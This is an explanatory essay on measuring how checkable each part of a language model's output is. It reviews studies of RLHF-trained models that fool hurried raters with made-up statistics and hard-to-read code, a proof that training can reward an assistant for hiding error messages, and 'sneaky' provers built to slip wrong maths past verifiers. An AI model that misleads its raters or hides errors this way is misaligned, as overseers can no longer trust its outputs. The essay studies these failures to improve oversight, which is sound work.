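# Measuring how verifiable each part of a language model's output is

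## What it means for one part of an output to be verifiable

A language model's answers usually mix statements that a reader can check in seconds, others that take hours of research or specialist knowledge to check, and a few that can't be checked at all. Local verifiability is how reliably a given kind of reader, with given time and tools, can tell whether one part of an answer is right or wrong. A part is any piece that can be right or wrong on its own, such as a claim, a cited sentence, a function in a program or a step in a calculation. The reader who judges it is called the rater.

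Suppose someone asks a model how long a (fictional) town's reservoir will last if the town draws 35,000 cubic metres a day, and gets this answer:

> The Harwick reservoir held 4.2 million cubic metres on 1 March (Harwick Water Board, annual report, page 12). At 35,000 cubic metres a day, the water will last 120 days. The code `days = volume / draw if draw > 0 else None` repeats the calculation for other figures. A hosepipe ban would be the cheapest way to make the water last longer.

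The answer contains a cited fact, a calculation, a line of code and an uncited judgement. A rater with the annual report can check the cited fact on page 12, anyone who can divide can confirm the 120 days, and a programmer can run the code. The judgement about the hosepipe ban comes with no source, calculation or code that a rater could check.

### Training on human approval

The difference matters mainly because of how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs or pick the better of two. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs get high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes actual correctness, which takes untimed experts or a thorough set of tests to establish,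 from the judgment of an individual rater with limited time, and both of these from the automatic score that training optimises. The three should mostly agree when raters can tell right from wrong, but when they can't, a wrong output that looks right scores as high as a right one.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give this worry a mathematical form. Write *s* for everything that happened while an AI system did a task, *o(s)* for what the rater saw of it, and *G(s)* for its true value. The rater can only respond to

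*G*<sub>obs</sub>(*s*) = the average of *G* over everything the rater thinks may have happened, given *o(s)*.

If the same events always look the same to the rater, ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the behaviour with the highest average *G*<sub>obs</sub>, which may not have the highest average *G*. Lang and colleagues prove that when it doesn't, the resulting system appears to perform better than it does ("deceptive inflation"), performs worse in order to make a good impression ("overjustification"), or does both. In their simplest example, an assistant installs software and can send error messages to a place where the user never sees them. If the user takes silence as a sign of success, training rewards hiding the errors.

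The proof concerns whole courses of action and an idealised rater, so it doesn't show where errors occur within an ordinary answer. A natural guess is that training removes errors from the parts that raters check well and leaves or even adds errors in the parts they check badly. Testing this requires a checkability score for each part.

### A probability that depends on the rater

Take a part *x*, a kind of rater *r*, a time budget *t* and a set of tools *k*. As a first attempt, the local verifiability of *x* is

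The verifiability of part *x* of an output, written *V*(*x*; *r*, *t*, *k*), is the probability that a rater of type *r*, working within time *t* and with the help of *k*, reaches a verdict on *x* that matches the ground truth.

Ground truth is the correct verdict, which someone has to establish independently of the rater. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, for example, raters had ten minutes and could run the code on their own test cases. The ground truth came from tests that people had written without a time limit, an average of 34 per problem.

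The number means little without *r*, *t* and *k*. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates and three language models to judge 40 answers to competition-style mathematics problems, with no working shown. The models were right 55% of the time when they had to answer at once and 85% when they could write out some reasoning first; the students were right 84% of the time. The 55% is low partly because the researchers picked items so that quick verdicts would fail on about half of them. Still, the answers were the same throughout, and only the rater and the amount of thought the rater could give changed.

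A time budget also limits a rater who never makes a mistake. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, assembled sets of claims from fact-checking datasets, put two false ones in each unreliable set, and simulated a reviewer who checks five claims at random and judges those five perfectly. With *n* claims of which *f* are false, and *b* checks, the chance that the reviewer finds nothing wrong is

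C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*),

where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items out of *n*. For ten claims that is 56/252, or 22%. For 80 claims it is 88%. Any particular false claim had an even chance of a check in the short set and one chance in sixteen in the long one. Real reviewers do not choose at random, but the arithmetic shows how a claim that anyone could refute in a minute may have low local verifiability simply because 79 others surround it.

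In this literature, "verifiable" often means checkable in principle, which is a weaker condition than being checkable with the tools available. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) counts a claim as verifiable if somebody could plausibly show it to be true or false. When its human annotators checked 320 such claims, each against up to ten web search results, they found 55% supported and about 3% contradicted, and could not decide the remaining 42%. Treating "verifiable" as a synonym for "checkable by code" is also unreliable. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports an audit in which only 17 of 940 features labelled "verifiable" ran an actual check, such as a program's tests, and 918 were surface statistics of the text.

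Local verifiability is also distinct from correctness. The reservoir figure is equally easy to look up whether it is right or wrong, and the hosepipe judgement may be true even though it is hard to check. For whole answers, Zhu and colleagues found that further training raised one model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems by up to 56 percentage points, while raters' ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones hardly changed.

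Verifiability is also different from the difficulty of the task. A large sudoku is hard to solve but easy to check. A model can easily write that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, but this is hard to check. When Song and colleagues looked at the search results for that sentence, none mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together.

How confident the wording sounds is also a poor guide. When Zhu and colleagues reworded explanations so that the expressed confidence matched the real chance of being right, raters were no better at catching errors.

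### Cutting an output into parts

Before scoring the parts of an output, evaluators have to decide where each part begins and ends. In code, the function is a fairly natural unit because it has inputs and outputs, so a programmer can test it alone. In a chain of reasoning, the unit is the step, but evaluators need a convention for judging steps that depend on earlier ones. If the Harwick figure is wrong, the 120 days is wrong as well, even though the division is correct. Judging a step given what it started from is usually more informative. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) uses the general term "evaluation units" for the smallest meaningful pieces that a checker can assess independently.

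Prose is harder to divide into parts because one sentence may contain several facts, so many researchers have a language model break sentences into short "atomic" claims. Song and colleagues define a claim as a single event or state, with whatever details of time, place and identity it needs to refer to something in the world. They exclude advice, fiction and opinion. By this rule, GPT-4's outputs contained 0.03 claims per sentence when it wrote stories and 2.31 when it continued passages from non-fiction books.

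Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, present Claimify, a system that splits an answer into sentences, drops content that nobody could verify, sets aside sentences that remain ambiguous in context, and breaks up what remains into claims that make sense alone. To test it, they wrote guidelines for which sentences count as verifiable. A sentence counts if it makes a statement that evidence could show to be true or false, and if the statement is specific enough that a fact-checker would know what evidence to look for. It doesn't matter whether such evidence exists or whether the sentence has a citation. Opinions, advice, speculation and generic remarks do not count, but a sentence that contains them can still count if part of it can be checked. For example, "The partnership between Company X and Company Y illustrates the power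 of innovation" counts because one can check that the partnership exists. The hosepipe sentence would probably divide annotators, because it reads as an opinion but a cost study could refute it.

Applying the rule takes practice. Three annotators labelled 6,490 sentences, and their agreement rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Automatic methods differ much more. Metropolitansky and Larson compared four claim extractors on the same 396 answers. The extractors produced between 7,475 and 29,036 claims each, and found at least one claim in between 40% and 99% of sentences.

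One difficulty with splitting text into atomic claims is that there is no natural point at which to stop. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits into a claim about each state, but one could also extract "California exists". Splitting can also change what a sentence means. Microsoft's blog post *Claimify* gives the example of a sentence about the World Trade Organization supporting trade barriers when member countries break their obligations. Without the condition, a fact-checker would probably call the claim false. In one worked example, Claimify set aside a whole sentence about a United Nations finding on contaminated water because it was unclear whether the UN or the writer had drawn the lesson at the end. Leaving out ambiguous sentences is sensible for fact-checking, but it is a loss when measuring verifiability, because these are the sentences a rater may struggle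 with.

The score depends on the unit being checked. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher. The sentence is half right if it is split into four claims (French, mathematician, philosopher, food critic), but entirely wrong if it is split into two ("a French mathematician" and "a philosopher and food critic") or left whole. The unit also changes a rater's score. A rater who objects to "French" but overlooks "food critic" has caught the only wrong sentence, but only one of the two wrong claims.

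Wanner and colleagues measured the effect on 500 biographies by GPT-4, using seven ways of splitting. Depending on the method, the average biography yielded 36 to 78 claims, and Wikipedia supported 35.6% to 56.1% of them. Most of that range in support comes from one method, which relied on a grammatical parse and produced odd claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The other six stayed between 51% and 56%, so the effect is moderate among competent methods. Deliberate padding is a bigger danger. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography that repeats "Biden is a human." ten times can get a perfect factual score. Such padding would inflate an average of local verifiability over parts just as easily.

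### Detection, misses and false alarms

Once the output is divided into parts and each part is known to be right or wrong, three rates describe a rater's performance. The detection rate is the share of wrong parts that the rater flags as wrong. The miss rate is the share of wrong parts that the rater accepts, so it equals one minus the detection rate. Several papers, including one by Wen and colleagues, call the miss rate the false positive rate because they treat "correct" as the positive verdict. The false alarm rate is the share of right parts that the rater flags as wrong.

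Consider 100 parts, of which 10 are wrong, and four imaginary raters:

| Rater | Wrong parts flagged | Right parts flagged | Detection rate | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Accepts everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Tosses a coin | 5 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
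| Reads carefully | 7 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 70% | 30% | 10% | 88% |

On detection alone, the best rater is the one who flags everything without reading. Overall accuracy fails in the opposite direction and puts the careful reader just below the one who accepts everything. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about a model that is right 90% of the time. The remedy is to give wrong and right parts equal weight:

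balanced score = ½ × (detection rate + 1 − false alarm rate).

The careful reader now gets 80% and the other three get 50%, which is what a verdict unconnected with the truth deserves.

Under the first definition, if *x* is right, a rater who accepts everything judges it correctly every time, so *V*(*x*) is 1 even though nobody has checked anything. A better definition averages the probability that the rater accepts the part when it is right and the probability that the rater flags it when it is wrong. Any actual part is either right or wrong, so experimenters must pool many similar parts or make a wrong version of a right part by planting an error (inserting one on purpose in a known place). Calling a part hard to verify just because raters missed its error looks circular, and avoiding that takes a more careful design.

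### Proxies

Human verdicts cost money, so researchers often measure something easier as a proxy for local verifiability. The Harwick answer illustrates the main proxies. An experimenter can change 4.2 million to 4.6 million in some copies and count how many raters flag the error. Time to verify is how long a rater takes to open the annual report and decide whether page 12 supports the figure. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence, which here depends entirely on page 12. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support, which here is at most one in four. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a piece of code, roughly its branching points plus one. It is two for the line above because of the test on `draw`. Step depth is the number of earlier steps that a step depends on. It is one for the 120 days, which depends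 on the reservoir figure. An experimenter can also compare raters' verdicts on the 120 days with and without the written-out division to see whether an explanation helps them.

These proxies can give different results. The hosepipe sentence contains no code, so complexity does not apply to it. It also rests on no earlier step, so depth makes it look as simple as the cited fact, even though a rater has less information for checking it than for any other part.

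## Raters with a time limit judging answers and programs

The most direct of these measurements is to show people outputs whose correctness the experimenter knows and count the wrong verdicts. Wen and colleagues did this before and after RLHF to see whether training on approval makes outputs better or only makes them look better. Their 7-billion-parameter models are far behind current ones, so the results illustrate how such training can affect raters but don't estimate the size of the effect for today's systems.

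### The design

For question answering, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Three to five people without a time limit had determined the correct choice for each question. Wen and colleagues cut the four choices to two, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and had the model pick one and argue for it. For programming, they used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems that the model answers by writing a Python program. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the dataset's tests.

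In one QuALITY run, the automatic score for RLHF came from a task-specific reward model based on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions. In another, it came from a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies and pick the better one. There was too little human data to train a reward model for programs, so the researchers imitated a rater. Raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the score rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' later verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters' own verdicts. Correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

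The QuALITY raters were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes to read the question, the passage and the model's argument, and to decide which option was right. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. Wen and colleagues had first hired 45 people for QuALITY and 20 for the programs, given everyone ten practice items, and dropped those who were careless, cheated or agreed blindly with the model. The people originally hired would probably have missed more errors.

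Raters gave their confidence that the output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. An "unsure" answer about a wrong output therefore counted as a rejection, so the miss rates understate how often raters failed to recognise an error. The confidence levels mean little because the programmers' pay scheme rewarded overstating confidence. A right verdict at full confidence earned $9 and a wrong one $1. At 75% confidence the amounts were $4 and $2, and "unsure" earned $2. A programmer with no idea whether a program worked would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by answering "unsure".

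### What changed after RLHF

| Training run | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Miss rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three runs while correctness barely changed. Wen and colleagues report that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. The 58.5% in the top row is worse than the 50% expected from flipping a coin on a question with two options.

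A little arithmetic on these figures gives the source of the extra approval. Write *A* for the share of outputs that raters approve, *E* for the share they judge wrongly and *C* for the share that are correct. Adding *A* and *E* counts every approved wrong output twice and every correct output once, so

share of outputs that are wrong but approved = (*A* + *E* − *C*) / 2.

In the run with the general reward model, *A* rose by 9.4 points, *E* rose by 7.4 and *C* fell by 1.8, so approved wrong answers rose by 9.3 points and approved right answers by 0.1. Practically all the extra approval therefore went to wrong answers. If we assume correctness didn't change in the other two runs, practically all the extra approval for programs also went to wrong ones, and with the task-specific reward model, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approved right answers fell by 4.8.

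Wen and colleagues computed the miss rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Comparing the same questions prevents a shift towards harder questions from being mistaken for an increase in misleading answers. Suppose a model gives ten wrong answers, five with obvious errors and five with subtle ones, and a rater catches only the obvious errors. The miss rate over all wrong answers is 50%. If training fixes the five obvious errors and changes nothing else, that rate rises to 100%, although no answer has become more misleading.

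The comparison is even more controlled for QuALITY because each question has only two options. Any two wrong answers to the same question must be identical, so only the arguments for them can differ. Wrong programs for the same problem may contain different bugs, so some of the rise from 29.6% to 47.9% may reflect a change in the kind of bug.

The common set is fairly small, with 250 questions from each dataset. The researchers drew 200 of these from questions that both versions of the model got right or both got wrong, balanced between the two, and 50 from questions that only one version got right. They then reweighted the verdicts to estimate approval, correctness and rater error for the whole dataset. Each miss rate is therefore based on about 100 questions. With one verdict per question, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about seven points. Increases of 18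 to 24 points are unlikely to be noise, but their exact size is uncertain.

### Did the raters just try less hard?

Records of the raters' work suggest that they put no less effort into the outputs from after RLHF. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes in both conditions, so their times can't show whether the later arguments needed longer. Reading a 5,000-token passage properly takes about 15 minutes. On programs, the average time rose from 540 to 558 seconds out of a possible 600. The programmers also wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones, as measured by the number of edits needed to turn one test into another.

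Error rates rose for most raters, not just a gullible few: 71% with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% on programs. The last figure comes from only ten programmers and is just inside the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.049). Raters did not know which version of the model had produced an output, and nobody judged the same question twice.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness instead of the imperfect scores, and had raters judge 160 of the 250 questions again. Correctness rose this time, and the miss rate rose much less than before. This supports the view that the imperfect scores caused the damage, not reinforcement learning itself. On QuALITY, though, the explanations were often unconvincing and left raters unsure. Since "unsure" counts as rejection, a poor explanation can keep the miss rate low without helping raters confirm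 a right answer.

### Where the raters went wrong

Raters gave a reason for each verdict, and these reasons suggest what fooled them. One QuALITY question was about the effect of redirecting money to open-access journals. The model chose the wrong option, that publishers' funds would increase, both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, it argued in general terms about subscriptions and fees. After RLHF, its argument included made-up statistics about gains to national economies, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree. In other cases, the model before RLHF argued for one option and then shifted to the other, which raters noticed. The model after RLHF stuck to its wrong answer throughout.

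When judging programs, raters often looked first for lines that would crash on unusual input. One problem asks whether a cinema clerk who starts with no change can sell 25-rouble tickets to a queue of people holding 25-, 50- and 100-rouble notes. The pre-RLHF program looked up the previous two people in the queue without checking that there were any, and the rater spotted this. The post-RLHF program contained no such line and passed all five of the rater's tests, but it was also wrong. In another case, the post-RLHF program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The pre-RLHF program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but failed the rater's first test. Post-RLHF programs also tended to have more tangled control flow and fewer helper functions, so raters relied more on testing than on reading.

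This account is plausible, but it comes from reading individual cases. The measurement is a single verdict on a whole output, so it can't show which parts are easy or hard to check. If a program has four functions and a bug in the third, a rater who approves it may have read the third function and missed the bug, or may have run out of time after the second. A rater who rejects it because of an imagined bug in the first function gets credit for detecting the error, although scoring each function separately would record a false alarm on the first and a miss on the third.

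These numbers therefore don't test the previous section's guess that training leaves errors in the parts that raters check badly. Wen and colleagues list their use of a single right-or-wrong verdict as a limitation, and suggest studying whether more detailed feedback is more robust.

### The dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found problems that the original paper does not mention. In both QuALITY runs, the reward model scored each argument without having the story it was about, and the language model had only the beginning of the story. The critics had GPT-4o check these shortened stories, and it judged that about 86–88% did not contain enough to settle the question. A model can't learn to answer correctly from such stories, and a reward model without the story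 can only reward arguments that sound right. When the critics reran the training, the resulting models chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

The programming run had a milder version of the problem. Training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the run with the general reward model. With the original setup, the score again rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%.

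They conclude that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original pattern, but their own results don't fully support this. When they shortened the stories again while keeping the newer model and new prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the score rose. So the change of model or prompts must have mattered too, and they did not test the two separately.

Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately. People with little time can't check every answer against a long story, so in their view a reward model that doesn't see the story imitates realistic supervision. They added that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that the model was neither told to deceive people nor directly rewarded for it. Chandna and colleagues object that judges in the earlier experiments that inspired this setup had other help, such as a tool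 for verifying quotations.

The critics have the stronger argument on whether this was ordinary RLHF, since a developer who wanted correct answers about a story would normally give the model the story. But their critique doesn't invalidate the rater measurements, because the human raters did have the passage and the critics did not repeat the human study. The measurements still show that in an extreme case, where the training score can't depend on the evidence, the resulting arguments fool hurried readers more often, even readers who have the evidence. In the notation of Lang and colleagues, the story was missing from *o(s)*. The objection applies less to the programming run, because passing two real tests is some evidence that a program works. Neither result gives a good estimate of how much standard RLHF raises miss rates.

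### Training for legibility

Training against a weak judge can also make outputs easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train models directly for "legible" reasoning, which they define as clear and easy to check. They used school maths problems and models from the GPT-4 family. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be correct. In the main runs, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

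Training alternates between the two models. The researchers first train the verifier on right and wrong solutions from earlier rounds. They then train the prover in two roles, which they set in its instructions: a "helpful" role with rewards for convincing correct solutions, and a "sneaky" role with rewards for convincing wrong ones. Let *V′* be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role. The reward is

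- *V′*, if *V′* is positive and the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky);
- −*V′*, if *V′* is positive and the solution does not suit the role;
- −1, if *V′* is zero or negative.

Wrong solutions that fool the verifier go into its training data for the next round, so the same trick soon stops working. The theoretical goal has two conditions. Completeness requires that the helpful prover always be right and that the verifier always accept its solutions. Soundness requires that the verifier reject every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write, so its miss rate must be zero even on solutions written to fool it. Neither condition holds exactly in practice, and Kirchner and colleagues test only approximate versions.

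In the human test, 75 raters had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator, scratch paper or internet. The researchers excluded four raters whose verdicts were indistinguishable from guessing, and collected 15,983 verdicts. Each rater got a balance of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training, so plain accuracy is close to the balanced score defined in the previous section, unlike the main miss rate in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

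OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that a prover trained on correct answers alone became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. Raters became slower and less accurate, especially on problems that the model could not solve reliably, and made nearly twice as many errors as on solutions from less heavily trained models. With the helpful prover, raters became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions as well as they had judged the starting model's, even though it solved many more problems.

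This experiment and the one by Wen and colleagues both trained a model to satisfy a judge weaker than the people who wanted the answers, but they had opposite effects on raters. This is probably partly because the reward in the prover-verifier game depends on the true answer as well as on the verifier's score, and the verifier keeps learning from solutions that fooled it.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding only the verifier's score, which is closer to ordinary RLHF, and found no significant change in raters' accuracy. But that comparison comes from a flawed pilot. Over a month, ten raters judged solutions in the order of the training rounds, with a limit of one minute for each, so practice or tiredness could have hidden a change. The finding that people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions in later rounds comes from the same pilot and is equally weak.

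When GPT-4 scored small portions of the sneaky solutions, the lowest score in each solution stayed low from round to round while the average rose, so the solutions still contained a flaw that GPT-4 could find, but more of the surrounding text was sound. In OpenAI's example, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution from a late round wrongly multiplies 3 by 5 to get 15 for Shawna's age. The next step correctly multiplies that 15 by 5, but the result makes the father 75 instead of 45. A rater's single verdict on the whole solution can't show whether the rater found the error in the first step, and GPT-4's scores can't replace a test of where people look.

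### The cost in accuracy

The legible prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. OpenAI puts its gain in accuracy at half of what correctness-only training achieved. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as about 60% and 80%. This loss is usually called the "legibility tax". If legibility always reduces accuracy this much, developers have a strong reason to leave their models' reasoning hard to check.

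Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the legibility tax was partly an artefact, because they had used the same text both to work out the answer and to explain it. They suggested separating the two, and Kim and Lee did so. In their setup, a solver model is trained only to get correct answers. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work in a form that a small verifier can check, and must keep the solver's final answer. To train the verifier, a sneaky version of the translator writes convincing solutions with wrong answers. It is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it.

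On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. A prover trained in roughly the original way reached only 22.3%. The models were again small (Llama-2-7B for solving and translating, and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier). The comparison may also overstate the new method's advantage, because the prover could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score.

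The larger gap is that nobody timed or tested human readers on the translated solutions. The translations generally became shorter and more structured in later rounds, which may help readers, but that is untested. A faithful translator also preserves the solver's mistakes, which occurred in about 43% of the problems. For those problems, it matters whether the translation makes the faulty step easier to see or more convincing, and accuracy figures don't measure this.

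## Planted bugs and how many of them reviewers catch

Experimenters who plant a bug in a program can check whether a rater's comments describe it, instead of relying on a single verdict on the whole program. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, with contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI. They mainly wanted to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of code, but they also measured how many bugs people find without it. The scores for people are less dated than those for models, which are mostly of historical interest because GPT-4 is several generations old.

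### Planting the bugs

Almost all the questions and answers came from the data that OpenAI collects to train ChatGPT. The researchers selected answers that were at least half Python and kept the largest block of code from each. Contractors then added a subtle bug to the code and described the bug as if they had found it in a code review.

In the paper's example, a function should return a list of *n* separate empty lists. The original code, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, does this. The edited code, `[[]] * n`, returns *n* references to the same list, so adding an item to the first list adds it to all of them. Both versions print the same thing when first run, so a reviewer who runs the function once won't see a difference.

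The contractors also had a model critic, and the researchers asked them to confirm that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. If it didn't, they were to make the bug trickier. Suppose the critic finds a certain bug with probability *p* on each independent attempt. The bug then passes the check with probability

1 − *p*³.

A bug that the critic finds 90% of the time has a 27% chance of passing, and one that it finds half the time has an 87.5% chance. The rule therefore removes bugs that the critic finds reliably, whether or not people find them easily. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce it strictly, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both themselves and the critic to find.

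Other contractors, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python, then reviewed the edited code. They could run the code and look things up in manuals. They could also decline a task, which they did 4% of the time. A review took a median of about 50 minutes, while the programmers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had ten minutes.

Other contractors scored the reviews, comparing four critiques at a time without knowing who or what had written them. They had a description of the planted bug and rated from 1 to 7 whether each critique pointed it out, never rating their own. They agreed more on these ratings than on whether a critique was comprehensive or contained a trivial complaint. Such scoring is much harder without a known bug. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a developer of OpenAI's later code reviewer says that even very experienced engineers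 struggle to tell whether a comment on someone else's code is correct.

### What people and models caught

Judging from a bar chart, the contractors caught roughly a quarter of the inserted bugs, even with most of an hour for each short piece of code. The two models, ChatGPT and CriticGPT, caught roughly 70 to 85%. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors caught fewer mainly because people working alone made fewer comments. They also mention gaps in knowledge, such as of particular Python libraries, and the difficulty of some of the bugs. They add that some people could surely beat the models, but that these contractors were representative of the ones who produce OpenAI's training data.

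An earlier OpenAI experiment gives a similar figure for prose. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues had people write deliberately misleading summaries. Other people spotted the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with a model's critique, according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022).

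A critique with more comments has more chances to mention the planted bug, so a high catch rate may partly reflect indiscriminate criticism. But guessing alone can't explain the gap. CriticGPT highlighted four passages on average. Four lines chosen at random from a 40-line program would include a given line 10% of the time, and the critique must also say what is wrong with that line. The models' critiques did contain many more trivial complaints and imaginary bugs than the contractors' did, though CriticGPT's contained fewer than ChatGPT's.

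McAleese and colleagues measured false alarms by asking whether a critique contained at least one imaginary problem. This gives a rate per review, but the balanced score from the first section needs a rate per part. An experimenter could measure the rate per part by giving the unedited code to a second group of reviewers and counting how many object to the line that the contractor later changed.

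Contractors who began with CriticGPT's critique often deleted comments or left them unchanged, and less often added their own. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone and contained fewer imaginary bugs than the model's. The detection rate for a person using a tool like this depends heavily on the tool. OpenAI has since written that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. OpenAI's later code reviewer can read the whole repository and run code, but developers still have to choose between catching more bugs and raising fewer spurious issues.

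### Bugs that someone had already caught

McAleese and colleagues also used bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own. These came from answers that a rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem. The researchers call them "human detected" bugs, as opposed to "human inserted" ones.

The appendix compares the inserted bugs with the detected ones. Human critiques more often covered every clear and severe problem when the code had detected bugs, so those bugs were probably easier to find. The inserted bugs got higher severity ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, but those ratings cover only bugs that a critique caught, so they give less information about the severity of missed bugs.

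The detected bugs are natural, but they are a biased sample because someone had to catch them first. Suppose there are 100 natural bugs, and any rater has an 80% chance of catching each of 50 easy ones and a 10% chance of catching each of 50 hard ones. On average, the first rater finds 40 easy bugs and 5 hard ones. A second rater who sees only those 45 would find an average of 32.5, or 72%, but would find only 45% of the full 100.

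The choice of set also changes how people compare with models. Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's only 63% of the time on detected bugs. Part of the drop is to be expected, because a person had already found every bug in the detected set.

### Answers that a rater had called flawless

The researchers also looked for errors in answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers were not about code. CriticGPT critiqued each answer, and when the critique named a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second person rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly 6% of the time.

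The two percentages have different denominators, so they don't show that critiques quadruple detection. The 6% is a share of all "flawless" answers that got a second look, and the 24% is a share of only those in which CriticGPT found something to criticise. If CriticGPT tends to pick out bad answers, even an unaided reviewer would mark down more than 6% of the ones it picks.

The missing number is *q*, the share of "flawless" answers that CriticGPT flagged. The assisted reviewers then marked down 0.24*q* of all "flawless" answers. Unaided reviewers marked down 6% of all "flawless" answers, so they marked down at most 0.06/*q* of the flagged ones, reaching that limit only if CriticGPT would have flagged every answer they marked down. This assumes the two samples of answers are alike.

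| *q*: share that CriticGPT flags | Share of all "flawless" answers that assisted reviewers mark down | Highest possible share of flagged answers that unaided reviewers mark down |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% | 60% |
| 25% | 6% | 24% |
| 50% | 12% | 12% |
| 80% | 19.2% | 7.5% |

If *q* is above 25%, showing the critique must have led reviewers to mark down more of the flagged answers. If *q* is 50%, showing the critique at least doubled the number they marked down. If *q* is 25% or less, the whole difference could come from CriticGPT flagging the worse answers.

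Some of the extra markdowns may also be mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that trainers sometimes mislabel an answer after reading about an imaginary problem. The markdowns rested on a second person's opinion, with no independent ground truth to check it against.

Neither percentage is a miss rate, because both are shares of the accepted answers rather than of the wrong ones. Suppose a rater accepts 1,000 answers and 60 of them are wrong. The miss rate is 50% if the rater also rejected 60 wrong answers, but only 10% if the rater rejected 540 wrong answers. Still, both results make it likely that answers with serious faults regularly enter the training data with top marks.

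### Journal reviewers

Medical editors planted errors in papers long before anyone did it with model outputs. *Peer review* (Smith, 1997) describes an experiment in which Fiona Godlee of the medical journal *BMJ* and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who replied spotted a median of two errors. Nobody spotted more than five, and 16% didn't spot any.

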